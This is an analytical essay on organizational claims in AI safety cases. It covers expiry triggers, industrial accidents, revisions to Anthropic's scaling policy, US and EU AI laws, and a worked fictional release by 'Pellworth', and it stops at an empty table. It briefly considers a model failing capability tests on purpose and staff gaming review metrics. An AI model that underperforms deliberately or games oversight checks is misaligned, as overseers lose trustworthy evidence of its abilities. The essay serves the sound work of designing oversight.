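Limiting new releases costs the company revenue, but no customer loses a service. Anthropic took this kind of step in November 2026 when it delayed the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The delay shows that a developer can accept the lost revenue, but no expiry trigger required it, so it doesn't show that a developer would delay releases because of a rule. Limiting new releases also doesn't reduce the risk from older models.

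Withdrawing a model in wide use is much harder. Customers will have built it into their own products, and some of these may matter for safety too, such as software that helps doctors or defends networks. People who lose access may switch to a competitor's model with weaker safeguards. A developer can reduce these problems by keeping an older model available, with its own valid safety case, and by giving customers a way to switch to it automatically. It can also release a model in stages, each of which ends unless someone renews the safety case. A six-week preview for 50 customers is far easier to stop than a service with millions of users.

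It is practically impossible for a developer to withdraw a model after releasing its weights. Anyone who has downloaded the model can keep running it, copy it and remove its safeguards. The developer can take down the official copy and warn users, but a determined attacker will ignore the warning. The safety case for an open-weight model therefore can't depend on anything the developer must keep doing after release, such as reading alerts. An expiry trigger could still stop the developer from publishing the next model on the same argument, but any premise needed to justify releasing the current model has to be right on the day of release.

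### How triggers fail

The staff at Bhopal who turned off the cooling also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, presumably because the chemical would now be warm enough in ordinary operation to make the old setting a nuisance. They were now treating the higher temperature as normal, so the alarm no longer showed that the plant had departed from its safe design. According to Leveson, a similar accident had killed one person the year before, and nobody had fixed the hazardous operation.

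An AI developer could do the same with a staffing threshold. If reviewers regularly spend 90% of their time on reviews, someone will propose raising the limit from 80% to 95%. There may be a good reason, such as software that has made reviews faster, but a manager under production pressure would also want the change. The safest rule is that any loosening of a threshold makes the claim lapse, and that someone outside the team has to approve the new figure. The company can also keep calculating the old indicator for a year, so everyone can see how often it would have given a warning.

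Public records make it harder for a company to change its safety goals unnoticed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) is an archive of safety goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified, with their original wording and target dates. One entry is a goal to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty combined. Anthropic reports that it met this goal in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target. Readers can compare the result with the original goal, which they couldn't do if the company had replaced the page.

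Companies can also collect so many measurements that nobody knows which ones matter. Just before the loss of Columbia, NASA's shuttle program was gathering 600 metrics a month. None of them helped to predict the accident or showed that the program was drifting toward greater risk. Leveson proposes tracing every indicator to an assumption and dropping those that aren't needed to prevent an accident. The airline's four indicators, by contrast, are easy for a board to discuss but probably leave out many assumptions that could fail.

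More indicators also mean more false alarms. Suppose a company checks 20 indicators a month, and each has a 2% chance of giving a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a month is:

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

The company would get about five a year. With 600 indicators, it would get about 12 a month, and staff would soon learn to ignore them.

Even a fairly accurate indicator gives mostly false alarms if real failures are rare. Suppose, again using invented rates, that a premise is false at 1% of checks, and that the indicator detects 90% of these failures but also gives a false alarm at 2% of the other checks. In 10,000 checks there would be 90 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so fewer than a third of the alarms would be real. This is a good reason to begin with a quick review and to add a second, different check rather than raise the threshold. For example, if the login records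 suggest that the night shift is short of staff, an auditor can telephone the shift before anyone restricts the model.

### When the framework changes

Many organizational claims cite the developer's safety framework, and developers revise their frameworks often. The biggest recent revision was version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, set the safeguards required at each level of model capability. GovAI, a research center, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of what competitors do from what it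 recommends for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched.

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change.

- Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended.
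- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and the political climate had turned toward competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic also said that it could have made the higher safeguards easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

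People at both Anthropic and Bhopal loosened a limit that had become hard to meet. But Anthropic announced the change, explained it and kept the old versions online, while the change at Bhopal removed a warning that the plant needed. Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, since a pause by the most careful developer might leave the least careful one in front, but any company under production pressure would find such an argument attractive.

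Suppose a safety case from January 2026 had claimed that Anthropic would hold back a model that lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did, and had cited the policy as evidence. From 24 February the revised policy no longer supported that claim, so the claim and anything that depended on it should have lapsed that day, whether or not the revision was wise.

Each claim in a safety case should record the version and clause of the framework it cites, and should lapse only if that clause changes in a way that matters to the claim. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July, or about once every five weeks. If each revision had canceled every safety case, the company would have had a strong reason to stop improving its policy. The middle column of the table lists some of the changes in Anthropic's record of revisions, and the last column applies this rule to hypothetical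 claims.

| Version in 2026 | Change | Effect on a claim that cites the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 24 February | Safeguards that once applied regardless of competitors become partly recommendations for the industry | "The company will pause if its safeguards aren't adequate" lapses |
| 3.1, 2 April | Clearer threshold for automated AI research | "The model is below the threshold" needs checking against the new wording |
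| 3.2, 29 April | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside review and must approve the reviewers | "Outsiders can review the risk assessment" gains support |
| 3.3, 26 May | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | "The model is below the threshold" needs checking |
| 3.4, 8 July | At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, instead of all staff with regular clearance | "Any employee with regular clearance can read the full report" lapses |

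The July change is small, and Anthropic made it because some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. But under version 3.0, Anthropic had pointed out that the many employees who received the full report could object if the public version left out too much. Anyone making a claim that relies on those objections would now have to show that the 200 or more recipients include people likely to object.

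An author inside the company can prepare for a policy revision, which Leveson would call a signpost, because the board has to approve it first. Outsiders may get no notice, since Anthropic promises only to publish each new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic's August Risk Report sensibly opens with a section on what had changed in the policy since the previous report, including both capability thresholds. However, the report came out about three months after the new weapons threshold took effect.

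When a claim lapses, a weaker one may be able to replace it. Since April, Anthropic's policy has stated explicitly that the company remains free to pause in any circumstances it thinks appropriate, and in November the company held back new models. An author could therefore write that Anthropic can delay a release for safety reasons and has done so. This claim has better evidence than the old one because it cites an actual decision. But it supports less of the argument, because it leaves the choice to executives each time, whereas the old claim was that the company would have to stop.

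## Who checks the claims and what the law requires

The developer writes the claims in a safety case, holds the records that could disprove them, and can usually launch sooner if they are judged to be true. For example, a staffing claim may expire on a set date, but the manager who has to renew it may be the one who reassigned the staff. That manager can renew a false claim without lying, simply by accepting the roster as proof of who was at work.

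Someone with less to gain therefore has to check. The candidates are internal auditors, outside auditors, regulators and the company's own staff.

### What each checker can see and compel

| Checker | Can see | Can compel | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Most records, on any day | Answers from managers, if the board backs it | The company pays its salaries and sets its budget |
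| Outside audit | Whatever the contract or the law opens to it | Little, but it can refuse to sign | The company usually chooses it, and it arrives after the event |
| Regulator | What the law makes the company send, and whatever else it can demand | Penalties, and in some industries a halt | It may have few experts and little idea where to look |
| Staff | What people actually do, including what leaves no record | Nothing directly | They risk their jobs, and each sees only a part |

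Internal auditors can compare the roster with the login records at any time, so they are the most likely to catch a claim soon after it becomes false. A regulator's powers depend on the law. Britain's nuclear regulator can halt a reorganization, whereas under California's AI law the attorney general's remedy is to sue for a civil penalty.

The checkers work best together. Suppose an employee reports that only one person answers misuse alerts at night. A regulator can confirm this only if it can demand the login records, and it may never think to ask about the night shift without the employee's report.

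The four organizations that began assessing OpenAI from the inside in November don't fit neatly into the table. They can talk to employees, but they are there by agreement with OpenAI, and no American law yet requires the company to show them records it would rather withhold.

### Checking delegated to Boeing

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of regulators letting a company check its own product. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. As Barkett and colleagues recount, Boeing had modified an old design rather than create a new one, partly so that airlines could avoid costly simulator training for pilots. Larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing compensated by adding software called MCAS, which could push the nose down.

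MCAS was originally a minor system for rare situations. During development, Boeing gave it more control over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor. An assessment found each change acceptable. On both flights, the sensor supplied false data, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots couldn't override it in time.

The Federal Aviation Administration left much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees for the sensible reason that the people who build an aircraft know it best. The arrangement had also worked for decades, and according to Barkett and colleagues, the trust it produced had come to replace independent checking.

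They see the same arrangement at AI developers, which define, carry out and enforce their own evaluations. The comparison is fair, although the law is different. Boeing needed a certificate, which the regulator could have refused, before airlines could fly the 737 MAX. The American state laws discussed below require no such approval for an AI model. However, people are unlikely to mistake a developer's system card for a government certificate.

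Even an independent auditor can end up in Boeing's arrangement if the developer selects the evidence. If the auditor asks for examples of concerns that reached the chief executive, the developer will probably supply favorable ones. The auditor should instead choose a set of dates and read everything staff reported on those days.

### The European Code of Practice

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the Code's criteria, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains.

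The Code addresses the organization more directly than the American laws do. It covers who is responsible for managing severe risks, what resources those people get, and whether the company has a healthy risk culture. It also requires adequate time for testing. A developer could turn each of these into a claim in its safety case, but it would have to set most of the thresholds itself, because the Code doesn't specify, for example, how many reviewers are enough.

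### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most of its duties to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics. These include "internal governance practices to ensure implementation" of the others, and how the company reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model. Neither topic requires the company to say who can stop the release or how many people did the assessment.

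Two other provisions give organizational claims more force. The first requires the company to comply with its own framework. If the framework says that two people outside the test team read the results before every release, a release with only one reader is a violation. The second prohibits the company from making materially false or misleading statements about that compliance, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

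The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold (about $1.4 million). The law also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since a promise of "appropriate review" is much harder to break than a promise of two readers.

Specific promises can make it easier for staff to report problems with legal protection. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report either a specific and substantial danger to the public or a violation of the act. An employee who knows only that the review team is overstretched may struggle to show a specific danger. But if the framework promises two reviewers and the company doesn't provide them, the employee can report a violation.

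The protection is fairly strong for employees who qualify. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

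The act lists who may receive a protected report: the state attorney general, a federal authority, and people inside the company with the relevant authority. An outside evaluator isn't on the list. The omission matters in disputes like the one over Tomek Korbak's contact with METR. Whoever is right about his dismissal from OpenAI, this part of the law wouldn't protect an employee for telling METR about a danger, even though OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate one. (Other employment law might.)

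### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law is closer to California's and requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

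New York also creates an office to oversee developers, housed in the state's Department of Financial Services according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and help pay for it. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50, a legislative tracker.

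An office with its own staff could learn more about developers than an attorney general who handles every kind of case. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a section on rulemaking, so the office may be able to ask for more detail later. The act has no section devoted to outside audits or to protecting employees who report problems.

### Illinois's SB 315

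Illinois comes closest to requiring someone independent to check the organization. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state to mandate independent safety audits. California considered third-party audits in earlier proposals but left them out, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

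The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

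The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". This is the closest any of the three state laws comes to addressing hold authority. The act leaves the method to the auditor, who could meet the requirement by reading a job description, which is weak evidence, or by asking what happened the last time the designated person objected to a release.

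Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer makes the redactions itself and can remove trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It could plausibly cite security to remove a finding that one person covers the night shift, in which case the auditor would know about the problem but the state might not.

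The table compares the European code with the two state laws that cover the organizational premises most extensively. New York's requirements for frameworks follow California's.

| Premise | EU Code | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing time | Must be adequate, with 20 business days as an example | No rule | No rule |
| Authority | Clear responsibilities | Developer describes how risk reviews feed into the release decision | As in California, and auditors assess whether senior staff are empowered |
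| Staffing | Resources for the people responsible | No rule | No rule |
| Escalation | Healthy risk culture | Anonymous channel and protection from retaliation | As in California, and employees can also report to the state's emergency agency |

### What none of the laws requires

None of the four requires a developer to publish how much time its testers had, how many people reviewed the results, or how a dispute over a release ended. They also do not require a developer to give anyone below the chief executive the power to stop a release.

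The update rules also concern documents more than people. California and Illinois require companies to review the framework annually and to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to it. Moving half the reviewers to another project without altering the framework triggers neither requirement. OpenAI reportedly broke up its preparedness team. Its governance framework names the Head of Preparedness, so abolishing that post might require a revision, but keeping the title and reassigning everyone else would not.

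The state laws may also not last in their present form. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York and California laws as possible prime targets. Illinois lets a developer follow a federal standard instead of the state's, but only if that standard requires equivalent independent audits. That condition would preserve the audit requirement if Congress passed a weaker standard and left state laws in place, but not if Congress overrode them.

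### Scoring the published frameworks

The laws rely heavily on frameworks, so what the frameworks contain matters. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets a score from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention the subject, to 100%.

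Risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and risk governance each make up a quarter of the total. Within governance, decision-making counts for 25%; audit, oversight, and advice and challenge for 20% each; culture for 10%; and transparency for 5%.

| Company | Governance | Internal audit | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 63% |
| G42 | 38% | 25% | 47% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 20% |
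| Microsoft | 25% | 50% | 32% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 0% | 37% |
| Amazon | 21% | 0% | 17% |
| Naver | 18% | 0% | 8% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 58% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 3% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% | 12% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 12% |
| Cohere | 7% | 0% | 7% |

Google's 12% for culture is the average of 10% for leadership's commitment to managing risk, 25% for risk culture in daily work and 0% for encouraging staff to speak up. Google almost certainly has some way for employees to report concerns, but its framework doesn't describe one. Culture makes up only 2.5% of the total, so a perfect score for it would have raised Google's overall score from 20% to about 22%.

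The scores are based on published text, not practice. xAI came second for culture, partly for promising to protect whistleblowers. But according to the same study, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. Some scores are out of date because Anthropic has replaced the policy that SaferAI assessed. The study also discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came second for governance.

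Scores on individual criteria are more informative than the totals. One criterion is whether the framework explains what resources, time and access the company gives to an internal team looking for unknown risks, and why these are enough. Nine companies scored 0% on it and the other three scored 10%. All 12 scored 0% on committing not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

The study also found that Google's framework had become less specific about who might review its decisions. Version 2.0 named three councils, and version 3.0 replaced their names with "appropriate governance function". Google may have had a good reason, such as a reorganization, but the change made it harder for outsiders to ask whether a particular council had met.

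### Whether safety cases become paperwork

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in flight over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, describes its flaws in a speech (Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*). The work, outsourced in 2004 and 2005, produced a lot of paperwork in which the aircraft was judged safe and obvious risks were missed. He criticizes the safety case for its bureaucratic length, obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and a prior assumption that the aircraft was safe.

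His criticisms of "compliance-only exercises" and "audits of process only" apply particularly well to organizational claims. Adding these claims could easily make a safety case worse by filling it with proof that every committee met and every form was signed, while the model itself gets less attention.

The offshore industry's experience supports the worry about length. Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation* puts offshore safety cases at 400 to 800 pages and says very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one. By comparison, Anthropic's first Risk Report was 104 pages long, according to Mowshowitz.

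One reply is that paperwork comes more from vague, unexamined claims than from organizational ones. "Two trained people are on duty at night" takes one line, and anyone on the night shift can say whether it's true. An author can also leave out any organizational claim that wouldn't change a decision if it were false. The people who do the work should read the claims about it before the company signs the case. That step would have supplied some of the operator input that Haddon-Cave found missing.

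This doesn't fully answer the objection. The Nimrod's safety case had authors and reviewers too, and a company under production pressure can write short, checkable claims about things that don't matter. Haddon-Cave's review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", presumably so that authors would start by looking for danger.

### Whether writing one biases the author

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar argument about AI in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He thinks asking researchers to argue that a model is safe will make them worse at judging whether it is. He expects the effect to be stronger because a company that couldn't make a good safety case would very likely go ahead anyway, so its staff would feel pressure to make the case look good.

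He would have developers publish a risk report instead. It would collect the important evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with relevant employees. It wouldn't have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk. Ideally, independent people working inside the company would write it.

Greenblatt also gives the main counterargument, which is about the burden of proof. Evidence will be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for evidence that would embarrass them. Missing evidence counts against a release if developers must argue for safety, but it looks like good news if they must instead report signs of danger. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should be on developers, but he doubts that "they couldn't demonstrate safety" would persuade anyone to stop them.

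The burden of proof matters a great deal for organizational premises. If nobody recorded how long the testers had, a risk report could truthfully state that there was no evidence of rushed testing. In a safety case, the claim that they had enough time would visibly lack support. But an author arguing for safety is likely to leave out Greenblatt's employee interviews, which may be the only way to learn that the testers felt rushed.

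Greenblatt suggests that a risk report might include a safety case along with criticism of it. The company would write the claims, and people who didn't write them would collect the evidence against them. Mowshowitz proposes that Anthropic's Risk Reports include a section on risks not considered. A similar half-page list would show readers which organizational premises nobody had examined.

### Whether people will game the measures

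Once a release depends on a number, people have a reason to improve the number without improving the work, and legal penalties make that reason stronger. Staff can close alerts early, managers can relax a threshold, and reviewers who must open 3,000 transcripts can open them all but read very little.

Auditors can make this harder by checking a random sample for quality. Suppose reviewers skimmed 10% of the transcripts and made up their notes. If an auditor rereads 30 at random, the chance of including at least one skimmed transcript is:

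1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%

If they skimmed only 1%, the chance falls to 26%. A small sample is therefore good for catching a widespread habit but can easily miss an occasional lapse. For organizational claims, the habit usually matters more, though the one serious finding could still be in a single skimmed transcript. An auditor also has to be able to recognize skimming.

Planted errors help an auditor tell whether reviewers are reading transcripts carefully. In a hypothetical example, careful reviewers find 80% of planted errors and skimmers find 20%. If the auditor plants ten errors and requires each reviewer to find at least six, a skimmer would pass less than 1% of the time and a careful reviewer would fail about 3% of the time. The reviewers must not know which transcripts contain planted errors, and the auditor must remove the errors before anyone uses the results.

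These checks don't work for everything. A survey of whether staff feel free to object is easy to influence, because a manager only has to mention that the score affects the launch. An author should treat such a measure as a reason to investigate and not make a release depend directly on it.

### Keeping the evidence private and publishing the result

Developers have legitimate reasons not to publish staffing figures and internal disputes. Staffing figures can help attackers, and they might lead a competitor to recruit a team's only biologist. If reviewers expect the press to report their objections, some will object less or do so only in unrecorded conversations. Greenblatt also warns that a company may respond to transparency by not looking for bad news.

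A developer could instead show the evidence to an auditor in confidence, and the auditor could publish which claims hold. The developer would publish the list of claims beforehand, so that it couldn't quietly drop one that was about to fail. An invented statement might look like this:

| Claim | Auditor's public finding |
|---|---|
| People outside the test team read every transcript before release | Holds |
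| Two trained people are on duty for serious alerts at all hours | Failed on 11 nights in March, and has held since 4 April |
| The head of evaluations can stop a release | Not established, because there was no refusal and no drill this year |
| Every reviewer gave a written opinion before the decision | Holds |

Readers would learn that the night shift had been understaffed, but not how the shifts work now. The last claim protects dissent without publishing it. Everyone must write an opinion, so writing one doesn't make an objector stand out. A missing opinion makes the claim fail, so a company can't avoid bad news by having no record.

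The "not established" finding is important because, without it, an auditor who found no evidence either way would be under pressure to choose "holds", and the developer would have no reason to run a drill.

Illinois's audit already has part of this structure, because the auditor sees more than the public does. It would come closer to the full structure if developers put their organizational claims in their frameworks and the law barred them from redacting the auditor's conclusion on each claim. Greenblatt suggests that independent reviewers should also say publicly whether the redactions hide important evidence of risk.

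The public would still have to trust the auditor, whom the developer chooses and pays. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning auditors or by repeating a few audits each year with its own staff. Some findings can't wait for an annual report. If the auditor finds that nobody is reading serious alerts at night, the developer and the regulator need to know the same day, but the public statement should wait until someone has filled the shift.

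## A worked example of one release

Pellworth is a fictional AI developer, and every figure about it is invented. It plans to release Pellworth 4, a small, cheap model that summarizes documents and answers customers' questions. Pellworth argues in its safety case that the model cannot materially help anyone carry out a cyberattack.

The argument is plausible only because the model is well behind the frontier. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the highest cyber capability level on OpenAI's scale, and OpenAI limited the released version to defensive uses, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026).

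### The technical argument and the schedule

Pellworth follows the template by Goemans and colleagues, which sorts attackers into levels of skill. It claims that the model can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. To test this, Pellworth gives the model 360 hacking puzzles, with five attempts at each. An apprentice solves about 90 of them, and the model solves 72. The claim has seven technical components:

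1. The attack scenarios include the easiest ones.
2. The puzzles about finding software flaws resemble the work that those attacks need.
3. So do the puzzles about exploiting flaws.
4. A score of 90 separates an apprentice from a non-expert.
5. The model's true score is below 90.
6. The testers used the best known methods to draw out its abilities.
7. The model wasn't failing on purpose.

Some failures are spurious, such as when the test software crashes or rejects a correct answer. Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving their methods until they see no more spurious failures. Pellworth therefore allows time to read the transcripts and repeat any faulty puzzles.

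| Weeks | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Run the 1,800 attempts |
| 5 to 7 | Read the 1,800 transcripts |
| 8 | Correct the faulty puzzles |
| 9 and 10 | Rerun them and read the new transcripts |

The release decision is due on the Friday of week 10. At ten minutes each, the transcripts take 300 hours to read. Four readers manage 20 hours a day between them, so they need 15 working days.

Pellworth writes its safety case in week 1. The model already exists by then, so this is later than Feakins and colleagues would like, but it is much better than writing the case in week 8 to justify a launch. In week 8, the author would probably treat whatever staff and time were left as the plan.

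### The four organizational claims

| | Testing time | Hold authority | Staffing | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Before the release decision, the testers run every puzzle on the version that Pellworth will release, and rerun every faulty one | The head of evaluations can refuse the release, and only the chief executive can override the refusal | People who know how real intrusions proceed, and who didn't run the tests, read the transcripts | Anyone who sees the model do better than expected can tell the head of evaluations directly |
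| Threshold | All 360 puzzles, with no faulty one left to rerun | No release without approval or a signed override, which the board receives within a day | All 1,800 transcripts, at an average of ten minutes or more | The report arrives within one working day, and a written answer follows within two more |
| Evidence | Dated logs and the model's digital fingerprint | Permissions in the release software, and a drill in which a refusal blocked a launch | The reading log, and the share of planted errors that readers find | The log of reports, and one unannounced test report a month |
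| Owner | Test manager | Company secretary | Head of evaluations | Head of internal audit |
| Defeater | The launch date will end the testing before the reruns are complete | The drill tested someone who no longer holds the post | Other duties take readers away from the transcripts | Reports go to someone who can no longer act on them |
| Expiry trigger | The launch date moves, or engineers change the model | The head of evaluations leaves, or the post moves | Any of the four readers leaves the team | Anyone named on the route changes jobs, or a monthly test result is missing |

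In week 1, Pellworth can answer all four defeaters. The schedule leaves two weeks for reruns, the drill tested the current head of evaluations, the readers have no other duties, and the reporting route works. Pellworth's reviewers are 95% confident in each claim, which is generous. For the authority claim, Pellworth would need 59 disputes without an improper override to justify that figure from its dispute record alone.

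### Calculating the confidence

If Pellworth has 99.3% confidence in each of the seven technical components, the technical argument on its own comes to about 95%. Adding the four organizational claims gives:

Product: 0.993^7 × 0.95^4 ≈ 0.952 × 0.815 ≈ 78%

Sum of doubts: 1 − (7 × 0.007 + 4 × 0.05) = 1 − 0.249 ≈ 75%

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either of their two methods for general use, because both give very low figures and hardly respond to how the argument fits together. But they still multiply by the confidence in a side-claim, and Pellworth's four claims work like side-claims. For instance, if nobody qualified read the transcripts, the score of 72 means much less. The product is therefore a reasonable choice here, although it is too low if one cause, such as pressure to launch, tends to make several of the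 claims false together.

The drop from 95% to 78% reflects doubt that was already there, though a chief executive may read it as damage done by the four claims. The shorter case gave 95% only because it treated all four as certain. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that if the lower claims in an argument merely "strongly suggest" the one above, either the reasoning is faulty or some claims are missing. Pellworth's seven technical components strongly suggest that the model can't help an attacker, and the organizational claims are among those missing.

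Stronger evidence would reduce the doubt. When two pieces of evidence for a claim are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts that remain after each. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automated analysis gives 90%. Together they leave a doubt of 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. If Pellworth found a second, independent piece of evidence of that quality for every organizational claim, its confidence in each would rise to 99.5%, and its total confidence from 78% to about 93%.

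The second piece of evidence has to be able to fail for different reasons than the first. A reading log and a manager's report based on that log are one piece of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby account for this by multiplying the result by their confidence that the evidence is independent. At 90% confidence, their example falls from 99.5% to 89.5%. That seems too low, since testing alone gave 95% and repeating the same evidence shouldn't make a claim less likely. Their formula for completely overlapping evidence keeps the 95%. For Pellworth, useless extra evidence would leave the total at 78%, and partly independent evidence would put it between 78% and 93%.

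### Weeks 5 and 6

On the Friday of week 5, the head of evaluations leaves for another company. The chief executive makes the deputy acting head and splits the team. Two of the four readers move to a product group, and everyone else now reports to the head of research.

Something similar happened at OpenAI in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after a reorganization that put the safety and research teams under one vice president. His work had included tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI named an interim head while it looked for a replacement. A safety case author can reasonably expect a departure and a reorganization to happen together, though this example doesn't show that OpenAI's testing got worse.

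Pellworth's personnel system automatically notifies the safety case's author of changes to the named posts, and three claims lapse the same day. The staffing claim has also lost its owner, the head of evaluations. Without the automatic notice, the escalation claim would still lapse when the next monthly test result failed to arrive, but the other two could stay in force.

On the Monday of week 6, a competitor announces a similar model. Pellworth's management brings the release forward by ten working days, to the Friday of week 8, and the testing-time claim lapses too. David Robinson, who complained of similar pressure when he left OpenAI, said AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

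Internal audit reviews the four claims by the end of week 6.

| Claim | Trigger | Defeater raised | Result of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold authority | The head of evaluations left | The drill tested someone who no longer holds the post | Unsupported. The software now asks for the acting head's approval, but nobody knows whether the acting head would refuse |
| Staffing | Two readers left the team | Other duties take readers away from the transcripts | Can't be met by the new date |
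| Escalation | A person named on the route left | Reports go to someone who can no longer act on them | False. A test report sat for three days in the former head's mailbox |
| Testing time | The launch date moved | The launch date will end the testing before the reruns are complete | Can't be met by the new date |

The staffing claim can be reviewed with arithmetic alone. The four readers finished 600 transcripts in week 5. The two who remain can work ten hours a day between them, enough to read 60 transcripts. In the 15 working days of weeks 6 to 8 they can read 900 more, so 300 will be unread on the day of the decision. There is no time left to correct the faulty puzzles and rerun them all.

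Without these four claims, the top claim is unsupported, and the 78% no longer applies. Pellworth shouldn't replace it with a lower figure. Barrett and colleagues point out that once a defeater leaves a claim unsupported, any probability attached to that claim or to those above it is meaningless, although figures elsewhere in the argument can remain valid. Pellworth can keep its confidence figure for each of the seven technical components, but it can't use them to justify the release until it repairs the rest of the argument.

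It is still true that the model solved 72 puzzles in weeks 1 to 4 and that four qualified people read a third of the transcripts. These facts are enough to justify further testing. They might also support a preview for a few carefully vetted customers, but Pellworth would have to write a separate case for that, based mainly on who those customers are and how the company controls their access.

### Restoring the case

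The escalation claim is the easiest to repair. Pellworth names the acting head as the recipient, tells the staff, and sends another test report. If it arrives within a day, the claim has support again.

The authority claim needs a new drill with the acting head. If the chief executive is about to choose the permanent head, the acting head also has a reason not to refuse a real release. A drill can't remove that concern, but Pellworth could reduce it by having the board choose the permanent head.

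The other two claims need people and time. Suppose the two readers return on Monday of week 7. By then the team has read 900 transcripts, and the remaining 900 take four readers seven and a half days. Correcting the puzzles takes another five days and the reruns ten, so the decision can happen at the end of Wednesday of week 11. That is three working days later than the original date and 13 later than the new one. If the two readers don't return, the work will continue until at least the end of week 12.

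The chief executive now has a clear choice between giving up the early launch and releasing the model without a valid safety case.

### The same weeks with the premises left unstated

Suppose instead that Pellworth had included only the seven technical components in its safety case. The same people leave, the date moves by the same amount, and the same 300 transcripts go unread. The case doesn't change, because none of the seven components is about a head of evaluations, a reader or a date.

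| What the decision-maker sees in week 8 | Premises stated | Premises unstated |
|---|---|---|
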